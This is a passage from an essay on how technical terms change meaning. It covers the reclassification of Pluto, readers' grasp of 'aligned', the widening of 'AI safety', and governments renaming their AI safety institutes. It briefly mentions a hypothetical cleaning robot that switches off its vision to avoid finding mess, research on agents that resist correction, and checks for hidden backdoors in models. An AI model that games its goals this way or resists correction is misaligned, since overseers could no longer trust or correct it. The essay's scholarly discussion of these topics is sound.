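| Picking out members | Clear change (p < 0.001) | Clear change (p < 0.001) |
| Completing a sentence | Change (p = 0.003) | No significant change (p = 0.089) |
| Listing characteristics | Change (p = 0.005) | No significant change (p = 0.38) |

On the two open-ended tasks, people who had read an explanation were about 20 percentage points less likely to call Pluto a planet. The illustrated version significantly changed answers on all three tasks, while the short text did so only on the picking task. The difference between the two versions was not significant, however, so the pictures may not have helped. For dinosaurs, people learned to classify a seagull correctly but still described dinosaurs as extinct about as often as before.

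Landes and Reuter conclude that it is fairly easy to change how people classify things when asked, and harder to change what comes to mind unprompted. They acknowledge that the picking task may have measured factual knowledge rather than a changed concept. People may also have acquired a technical sense alongside the everyday one, as they have with "fruit", which includes tomatoes for botanists but not for cooks. They found no sign that the effect depended on the length of the gap, but three days is too short to show whether a change will last for years.

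The control group also indicates how far the IAU's definition had spread on its own. Landes and Reuter estimate that sixteen years after the vote, 60 to 80 percent of the platform's American and British users still had a concept of "planet" that included Pluto.

In November 2024 the researchers asked another 180 people how similar Pluto is to a typical planet, or an eagle to a typical dinosaur, on a scale from −3 to 3. Pluto scored 0.45 on average and the eagle −1.17. While 49 percent agreed that Pluto is "technically not a planet", only 16 percent agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. "Planet" may therefore have been easier to revise because many participants had already heard about Pluto's change of status. Similarity is a less convincing explanation, because Pluto's resemblance to other planets ought to make it harder to exclude. The researchers also wondered whether narrowing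 a concept is easier than widening one, but comparing two concepts that differ in so many ways can't settle that.

### Labels, thoughts and the world

Landes (2025), in *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical*, distinguishes three things that affect whether a change spreads: the label (how the word looks and sounds), thought (what people associate with the word), and the world (including physical objects, institutions and social norms). Each can help or hinder a change in the others. For example, the discovery of Eris gave astronomers a reason to redefine "planet" that they would not otherwise have had at that time. Most people have no comparable reason to adopt the botanical sense of "berry", which includes aubergines, because the everyday sense causes them no trouble when they order dessert.

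Labels can mislead people who have never seen the definition. Landes's example is "social distancing", which asked people to keep physically apart, not to become less sociable. "Dwarf planet" has the same weakness. Schilling reported that the majority in Prague explicitly intended that dwarf planets not count as planets. But the phrase sounds like the name of a small planet, and Cooper notes that some people argued Pluto was still one.

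### Old inferences from new senses

People who know and accept a new definition may still be unable to reason with it reliably. In *Conceptual control* (2020), Fischer uses "conceptual control" to mean the ability to bring one's understanding and reasoning into line with a definition, and he argues that this ability has gaps.

Hearing a word automatically activates a stereotype, a set of features that usually go together. For "see", these include looking at a thing, having it in front of you and knowing that it is there. When someone says that Jack sees a risk, listeners keep the idea that he knows about it but have to suppress the idea that it is in front of him. Fischer and his colleague Engelhardt tested whether listeners manage to suppress that idea.

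Participants read sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind". In both, "sees" means roughly "knows about". People generally know their past problems better than their future ones, and participants in a preliminary study found it more plausible that Jack knew what problems he had had than that Joe knew what problems he would have. When the sentences used "sees", participants rated the one about Joe more plausible. Their pupils also widened and they spent longer reading "he left behind", both of which are signs of mental effort. Apparently they had inferred that whatever Jack sees must be in front of him. In another preliminary study, participants had been highly confident that this inference doesn't work when "see" means "know".

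Fischer expects such errors when one sense of a word is far more prominent than the others, listeners use its stereotype to interpret a less prominent sense, and only some of the closely linked features in that stereotype still apply. In the documented cases, the dominant sense accounts for at least two thirds of the word's uses. Saying that one is using the word in a special sense does not prevent the error. Fischer thinks the philosopher A. J. Ayer made it after introducing a sense of "see" in which Macbeth can see a dagger although none is there. Ayer reasoned that since there was no physical dagger, Macbeth must have seen a non-physical one. That follows only if seeing a thing requires it to exist, which Ayer had just ruled out.

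The experiments on "see" are limited here because they used an established secondary sense and did not teach anyone a new one. Fischer argues that the findings extend to newly defined senses because these are even less familiar, and he cites an experiment that found similar errors with the philosophers' sense of "zombie".

Adding information to a stereotype is much easier than cancelling part of it. "I saw the doctor yesterday" causes no difficulty, because a medical appointment normally involves seeing the doctor in the ordinary sense too. Fischer therefore advises reformers to choose words whose existing associations are compatible with the new sense. This qualifies Koch's argument that there is some reason to keep the old word when improving a concept. The problem can also weaken as a new sense becomes common. Words such as "homophobic" still make people think of a mental health condition,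 but early findings suggest that the association no longer affects their later judgements.

### What a reader would do with a narrow definition of "aligned"

Suppose someone learns the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. If she has mostly met the word in articles about making AI good for humanity, "aligned" probably makes her think of a system that tries to help, generally succeeds and is safe to use. The definition requires only that the system try, so a system can meet it while misunderstanding the request or helping a fraudster. But in most of the examples she has seen, good intentions and good results go together, and Fischer expects suppression to fail in such cases.

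If asked directly whether a system that does its best for a fraudster is aligned with him, she could probably apply the definition and say yes, much as Landes and Reuter's participants could classify Pluto. But if she read a week later that a company had released an aligned model, she would tend to assume that the model was safe. She would also likely be puzzled by a sentence saying that an aligned system caused an accident, although the definition allows this.

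Complete newcomers might have less trouble with the narrow definition than people who have read a good deal about AI, because "aligned" in ordinary English means lined up or in agreement, which fits the definition fairly well. Researchers who use the narrow sense every day should also have less trouble. Officials and journalists are probably the most likely to misread the word, because they see it often and mostly in its broader sense. A definition at the front of a report is unlikely to prevent this. Writers could do more by ruling out the broader sense where readers might assume it, for instance by writing that a model is "aligned with its operator, who may be a criminal".

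### What astronomers had and AI researchers lack

Astronomers had one organisation whose decisions teachers and publishers were prepared to follow. In AI, companies, standards committees and legislatures all define terms, but none has the standing to decide for the whole field.

After the discovery of Eris, the IAU also believed that it had to decide what counts as a planet. Funders and regulators have to decide what counts as AI safety, but each can decide separately, and their answers don't have to match. The IAU's answer was also easy to pass on because it came with a list of eight names, which a teacher could teach correctly without having heard of the Kuiper Belt. There is no agreed list of aligned systems that could be taught in the same way.

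Pluto's researchers lost relatively little when Pluto stopped being classed as a planet. The AAS Division for Planetary Sciences assured teachers that New Horizons would still visit Pluto and that scientists would keep studying it. A project that no longer counts as "AI safety" may lose its funding, so its staff have a much stronger reason to oppose the new definition.

AI research shares some of astronomy's advantages. Outsiders generally want to use its terms as specialists do, and many have already heard the words. That familiarity may have helped Landes and Reuter's participants with "planet". But AI research is also divided, as astronomy was over "planet", between groups that need the same word for different purposes. Researchers who study orbits and researchers who study geology still disagree about Pluto after twenty years, even though they can examine the same photographs of it. People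 who disagree about whether "aligned" describes a system's intentions or its results have even less evidence to settle the matter, and they have no body with the IAU's authority to hold a vote.

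## How "AI safety" came to cover more

Over about ten years, researchers, companies and governments applied the phrase "AI safety" to more and more kinds of harm, though nobody ever voted on its meaning. They still disagree about what it originally meant.

### From extinction to cleaning robots

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) reports that for most of the previous decade, a small group of people informally used "AI safety" to refer to their worries about largely theoretical catastrophes. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. The group's best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

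*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Yudkowsky in calling an artificial general intelligence (a system with the full range of human abilities) "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That is far more risk than aviation regulators would accept, and the standard makes sense only to someone who thinks the likely alternative is much worse. The post also objects to calling its writer an "AI safety" researcher, on the grounds that making such a system safe is only one part of the problem.

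David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-time member of this community, argues in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to try to make work on extinction respectable, by broadening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example of the broader usage is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

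Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its vision so that it no longer finds any mess. It might need to find out whether a stray object belongs to someone when its owners have little time to answer. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits it had learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Researchers could take an interest in these problems without believing in superintelligence, and a graduate student could start experimenting on them straight away.

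In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues also noted that public discussions often referred to reducing accident risk as "AI safety", and that much of the discussion of accidents had highlighted extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. They thought these scenarios unnecessary and apt to produce imprecise speculation. This motive differs from the one Krueger describes, though they may well have had both. Krueger presents his account as one participant's interpretation.

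The widening of 2016 was also quite limited. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but they treated accidents as a separate class of problem. Their definition was broader than their intentions, however. They wrote it with examples like robots knocking over vases in mind, but it did not limit the kind of harm that counts, which gave critics a way to bring in other harms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matched three of the five problems to real uses of AI and looked for aspects of each case that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

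Krueger thinks the bid for legitimacy partly succeeded, and he cites Yarin Gal as evidence. Both directed research at the British government's AI Safety Institute, which Krueger helped to start. Gal described his field only as "AI safety", not as "AI existential safety". The phrase had attracted a respected scientist who did not share the original preoccupation with existential risk. Wording was probably not the only cause, since much else happened in the same period. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists for 2016 the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the growth of OpenAI's safety work and the Obama administration's efforts to understand the subject.

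People who cared mainly about extinction now needed another way to say so. Some distinguished "long-term" from "short-term" safety. Krueger disliked this distinction because it assumed the danger was far off and lumped research on fairness together with research on car crashes, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. Others added "existential", or switched to "alignment". A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* explained the switch by saying that "AI safety" had come to mean other ethical and security concerns. Another, who taught the subject to undergraduates, preferred "AI safety" because newcomers found it much clearer.

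### The spread to bias and content moderation

The American government used "safe" in a broad sense in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, when most accounts say the term "AI safety" next widened. The first principle of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the sociologist Alondra Nelson led the work on, was "Safe and Effective Systems". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads this principle as covering discrimination and bias as well as other unintended harms.

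In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the technical agenda then setting priorities for AI safety was inadequate. Large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models and was planning a summit. Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. They wrote that unchecked digital technologies had served power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe meant reducing the risks to those values too.

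The summit took place that November at Bletchley Park. In a speech timed to coincide with it, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals, communities and institutions (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*). The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' joint declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

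By March 2024, when Albergotti wrote his report, the American AI Safety Institute had a mandate that included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills. Google had moved most of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. Its Gemini model had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and people were discussing the ethnicity of figures in generated images as an AI safety question. Albergotti thought this broadening was a mistake. He compared it to asking the agency that protects American workers from physical injury to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

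The people he interviewed objected for different reasons. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for having banks' AIs make fair loans, because different problems need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, advised people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes". Mike Solana, an investor who often criticises content moderation, called the confusion deliberate and said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisers feared that "AI safety" would become another name for what conservatives call "woke AI".

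That fear proved reasonable. Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests later conflated "AI safety" with wokeness to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and that some "AI safety" work was rebranded as "AI security". He is unsure how well the tactic worked, but says it was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models.

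Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on AI bias were broadening every term for anti-extinction work to stop that work. There is some evidence of hostility. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) expected to find each field telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Häggström, a mathematician, acknowledges that he sympathizes mostly with safety. But asking people to stop talking about extinction is different from taking over their vocabulary, and Lazar and Nelson gave a reason for the broader sense that is unrelated to sabotage.

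The two sides may also be competing less than they suppose. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after a burst of publicity about extinction, and an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethical problems. Neither study is conclusive. But when a grant programme has a fixed budget for "AI safety", a wider definition leaves less for each applicant.

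### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular scientific assessment, and its two full editions show how unsettled the meaning of "AI safety" remains. The first, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It uses the term in close to the broadest sense anyone has proposed, with sections on biological attacks and loss of control as well as bias, privacy, jobs, market concentration, the environment and copyright.

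A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the new edition no longer addresses bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright. The writers wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, rather than duplicate them. They kept sections on scams, jobs and human autonomy, so they did not return to the extinction sense of "safety". They also did not say that bias is not a safety issue. Nelson was a senior adviser to both editions.

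Bengio and colleagues justify the narrower focus by citing the Bletchley declaration, which they read as mentioning particular safety risks at the frontier separately from broader impacts on human rights and fairness. Tasioulas had read the same declaration as including human rights in safety. If careful readers can disagree about whether one text uses "safety" broadly or narrowly, counting how often institutions use the word will not reveal much about what they mean by it.

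People still use "AI safety" in the narrow sense. Häggström uses "AI safety" for work focused on existential risk and "AI ethics" for work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The Transformer article *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts "AI safety insiders" with members of the public who oppose AI. Krueger thinks the phrase has "come full circle" because people use it as shorthand for preventing extinction, although it also covers the larger set of concerns.

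### Three accounts of the original meaning

Yudkowsky and Krueger both say that "AI safety" first meant preventing catastrophe and was diluted as it came to cover other people's problems. Yudkowsky suspects his opponents of diluting it, whereas Krueger says his own community did so first because it seemed strategically useful. But if the community adopted the phrase around 2015 because it was broad, the narrow sense can hardly have been the original one. Krueger could answer that the community had already been using the phrase informally, which fits Albergotti's account, or that insiders always understood it narrowly, whatever outsiders took it to mean. He wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk.

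Nelson gave Albergotti nearly the opposite account. She said academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and trust and safety teams at technology companies then built on their work, with both using a broad definition of safety. In her account, Britain's AI Safety Institute came later and tried to narrow the subject to technical issues with future systems, so Harris's speech was consistent with the earlier definition.

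The Blueprint supports Nelson as far back as 2022, but her own article in *Science* is harder to reconcile with the claim that the phrase "AI safety" was always broad. Lazar and Nelson call AI safety a "young research program" and contrast it with trust and safety teams, which would be odd if AI safety had always included those teams' work. Her description of the British institute is also too simple, because the institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. Nelson's claim is stronger if she means that people had long worked on making algorithms safe in a broad sense, whatever they called it, but the dispute is about the name.

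### Safety science and concept creep

Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York reject both starting points in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They measure change from the meaning of "safety" in safety science, the discipline behind safety standards in cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers assess how likely and severe each harm is, and then somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

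Fearnley and Habli borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used the term in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. The word has since spread to milder cases (vertical creep), such as acts that are unintentional or happen only once. It has also spread to new kinds of cases (horizontal creep), such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online. Later research extended the theory to words for preventing harm, including "safety".

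On this account, "safety" has crept horizontally in two directions. One is towards systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages people because of their race, or fabricated news that weakens trust in elections. The other is towards existential risk, such as a superintelligent system that takes control of infrastructure or weapons. Yudkowsky's concern and Nelson's are equally additions to the term's meaning in safety science.

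Vertical creep has extended "safety" to milder harms to health. Safety engineers traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage. AI researchers now also count anxiety, loneliness and dependence on chatbots, and some want safety tests to measure effects on users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli cite a study in which mental health worsened for more than a third of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots, and vulnerable people were particularly affected. They think concern for vulnerable users explains much of the change, because a conversation that is harmless to most users may be dangerous to a few.

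Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for their baseline definition of safety. Many writers already regard AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. International standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, use the definition. Safety scientists also broadly agree on it, so it gives a clear point of comparison. These are good reasons to use the definition as a baseline, but they don't show that people who said "AI safety" in 2010 or 2015 had it in mind. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. Some of what they call creep may therefore be a difference between two fields that never shared a definition.

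Fearnley and Habli's treatment of extinction is also open to question. Death is the central harm in safety science, and a catastrophe that kills everyone is the same kind of harm, even if its cause is new and its probability is very hard to estimate. They reply, in effect, that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. Those losses do go beyond harm to health, property and the environment, but the outcome that most worries Yudkowsky, everyone dying, does not.

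Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the creep has been good or bad overall. A broader idea of safety encourages people to examine how different harms interact. It may also improve safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers have to list the harms that "safety" covers once they can no longer assume everyone knows them. But the breadth has also caused conflict among researchers, and it helps companies present general improvements in their models as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

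### A count of the research

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what safety researchers work on. They worried that equating AI safety with existential risk would exclude researchers who approach the field differently, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as design or training. The search found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did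 not present safe AI as part of their motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing when the picture is blurred or the training labels are wrong. The second largest dealt with the lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a model reached its answer, and the third with systems whose designers had misunderstood the requirements. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural continuation of older engineering traditions and that the field should welcome many motivations.

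Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's figures show that plenty of peer-reviewed research on reliable AI has nothing to do with extinction. They are weaker evidence of how researchers use the phrase "AI safety". The search would find a paper on making a classifier robust to noise if it gave safety as a motive, even if the researcher had never called the work "AI safety". It would also miss much of what the extinction-focused group wrote, because that group published largely in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the omission of preprints and forum posts among their study's limitations.

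The results don't support Nelson much either. None of the eight types is bias or discrimination, although privacy appears under two of them. The search terms did not include "fair" or "bias", so that absence may also be due to the method. The review best supports an engineering tradition close to Fearnley and Habli's baseline.

### What would settle the history

A phrase can be diluted only if it once had a narrower sense that enough people shared for it to count as the meaning. Yudkowsky and Krueger may be right that "AI safety" had such a sense in their own circle, but it may never have spread beyond what Matsui would call a dialect. In that case, outsiders who used the phrase broadly were not diluting it, because they had never used it narrowly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had begun working on AI safety at OpenAI, said in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought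 "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms.

Dated documents could settle much of this history, and the few already known show that engineers were writing about safe AI long before 2015. Fox's *Safe expert systems* (1990) discussed decision-support software for medicine and industry, where a bad decision may have critical consequences. In 2000 he and Subrata Das published a book on AI in hazardous applications, which he recommended to other researchers in a 2001 message headed *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*. These titles put "safe" or "safety" close to "AI" or "expert systems", but do not contain the phrase "AI safety".

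In MIRI's interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser said that Fox had spent many years studying "AI safety issues", particularly in medicine. Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015, so someone at the centre of the extinction-focused group was willing to use the phrase for medical software. This counts against the view that "AI safety" originally referred only to extinction risk. It could also be an early example of the group borrowing respectability from established engineers, as Krueger describes.

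People can always argue this way about single documents, so a proper test needs a large collection of dated texts. Researchers could gather every use of the exact phrase "AI safety" up to 2016 from engineering journals, machine-learning conferences, newspapers, company documents and forums. For each use, they would record which harm the writer meant, preferably without knowing who the writer was. The three accounts predict different results.

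| Original meaning | What texts from before 2015 should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe (Yudkowsky, Krueger) | Most uses concern superintelligent or uncontrollable systems | Frequent use for cars, medical software or unfair decisions |
| Broad from the start (Nelson) | Researchers on bias and online harm call their own work "AI safety" | They use other names and treat "AI safety" as somebody else's field |
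| Safety science (Fearnley and Habli) | Engineers use the phrase for injury, damage and pollution | Engineers seldom use the phrase, or use it for other harms |

The pattern of use would matter more than the earliest example, because one stray use in 1990 does not make a convention. Each kind of source should also be counted separately, since forums contain far more text than engineering journals and would dominate a combined count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383 papers would be an easy place to start, because someone could check which of them use the phrase "AI safety" and from what year.

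The search may well find that engineers and people worried about extinction each started using the phrase independently. Then there would be no single baseline, and whether the phrase has been "diluted" would depend on which group's usage we start from. Even if one group clearly used it first, that group would have only a historical claim to the phrase, which is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, also ask what the field should want it to mean.

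## Governments that took "safety" out of a name

In February 2025 the British government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The American government did the same to its own institute in June, and the international network they both belong to followed in December. None of them proposed a new definition of "AI safety", and the name changes don't show whether anyone outside government stopped using the phrase. A new name also doesn't necessarily change an institute's work, which is better judged by what its staff did afterwards than by ministers' announcements.

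### Britain's AI Security Institute

When the institute was new, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan described its subject as "advanced AI safety for the public interest". According to SC Magazine UK, it was to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing the risks. Her successor, Peter Kyle, announced its new name, the "AI Security Institute", at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

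The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the name was changed to reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

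These claims aren't quite consistent. Adding a new team is a small change. The institute had also earlier treated bias as relevant to safety, so Kyle did remove bias from its stated remit, though work on it may not have taken much of the staff's time.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) said in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. In a letter of the same date to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave another reason, which concerned appearances, that the change "brings us into line with public expectations" of such a body.

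The institute's remit still included AI escaping human control, now under the heading of security, as well as threats from criminals and hostile states. In both texts, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks may come from "the models themselves", and he told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with those risks. This comes fairly close to the separate name Yudkowsky had asked for, although he had not asked for it to cover fraud.

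People who favoured a broad sense of "safety" had more reason to regret the name change. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, told UKAuthority that the government seemed to be moving away from "safety" towards "national security".

The institute kept studying advanced models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. Apart from the institute's name, that description contains neither "safety" nor "security".

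### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Kyle had stressed continuity, but the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented his renaming as a break with the past. On 3 June 2025 he announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He did not explicitly criticize the word "safety", which appears in the statement only as part of the old name.

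National security was still central to the new remit. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test for capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" could matter a good deal, because risks from systems that don't exist yet are hard to demonstrate. CAISI would also compare American systems with adversaries' systems, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The new remit does not list privacy or workforce skills, which were in the old institute's mandate in 2024.

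Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took nearly the opposite view. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a description of the change as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name".

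Carvao is right about CAISI's priorities. In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center, listed five focus areas for it (NIST, 2026). They included spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China. Only one of the five, "secure deployment", comes close to the old institute's purpose.

But the description MacKenzie quotes fits much of the daily work. NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, advice on handling incidents while training and testing models, and a joint project with the British institute. In November 2026 the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. Someone hired in 2024 to work on AI safety would find most of these tasks familiar.

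The center's worst troubles came later, while it was still called CAISI, and had little to do with its name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, one director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain systems. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

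### The network and the summits

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. Its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aimed "to advance AI safety". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then, the British and American members had already dropped "Safety" from their own names.

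Evaluation had been part of the members' work from the start. The new name mentions evaluation but not its purpose, safety, which may make it easier for governments with different aims to cooperate. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a meeting in Seoul since the change, where members continued to work out good practice in evaluation.

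The word also disappeared from the titles of the governments' AI summits:

| Summit | Place | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park | 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | 2024 |
| AI Action Summit | Paris | 2025 |
| India AI Impact Summit | Delhi | 2026 |

The summit titles are weak evidence about vocabulary. They belong to separate events with different hosts, and participants can keep using a word that a title drops. In Seoul, for example, governments released a statement of intent on cooperation in "AI Safety Science", which later became the basis for the network. "Action" and "Impact" also don't name a field. Researchers might describe their work as AI security instead of AI safety, but they are unlikely to describe it as AI action.

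### Renaming AI itself

On 29 September 2026 President Trump also replaced "artificial intelligence". His executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The official reason, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), was that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Consultation was brief. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump held an online poll in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.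 For now, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology as the old one.

Few people who want to change a word have had as much power as Trump, who could give orders to the agencies and called people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Many officials complied. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* page now describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". But Giella found both terms in use ten weeks later. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not say "SI" either, except for a model at or near superintelligence.

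Thomasson's account predicts roughly this result, although the change inside the agencies was incomplete. The new label, "superintelligence", was already in use among AI developers, who typically mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The order defines it as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which would include software that suggests films. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, he plainly meant the developers' sense, but an official using the order's definition would think the ban also covered film recommendation software. In federal documents, researchers who worry about superhuman systems have lost a word they need to distinguish those systems from ordinary software.

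### Did others switch to "AI security"?

One problem with "AI security" is that "security" already has a meaning in computing. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* took the British change as a move towards defending against cyberattacks, which are only one of the dangers Kyle named. The two governments also use the word slightly differently. Kyle was mostly concerned with protecting the public from what people might do with AI. Lutnick wanted that too, but his list begins with the security of AI systems, which means protecting the systems themselves. "Security" also suggests an attacker, so it doesn't fit well when a model causes harm without anyone attacking or misusing it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was entirely about such accidents.

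American officials had already used "security" alongside "safety" before they dropped "safety". President Biden's order of October 2023 was titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and President Trump's order of June 2026 was titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

Journalists have not settled on a substitute for "safety". In June 2026, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) called CAISI an "AI security center". A month later, PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) used "safety" for the head of the same body, a year after the word was removed from its name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used neither word. The Associated Press was still writing "US center for AI safety" in November. TechSpot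 reported the change of term from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" under the headline *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

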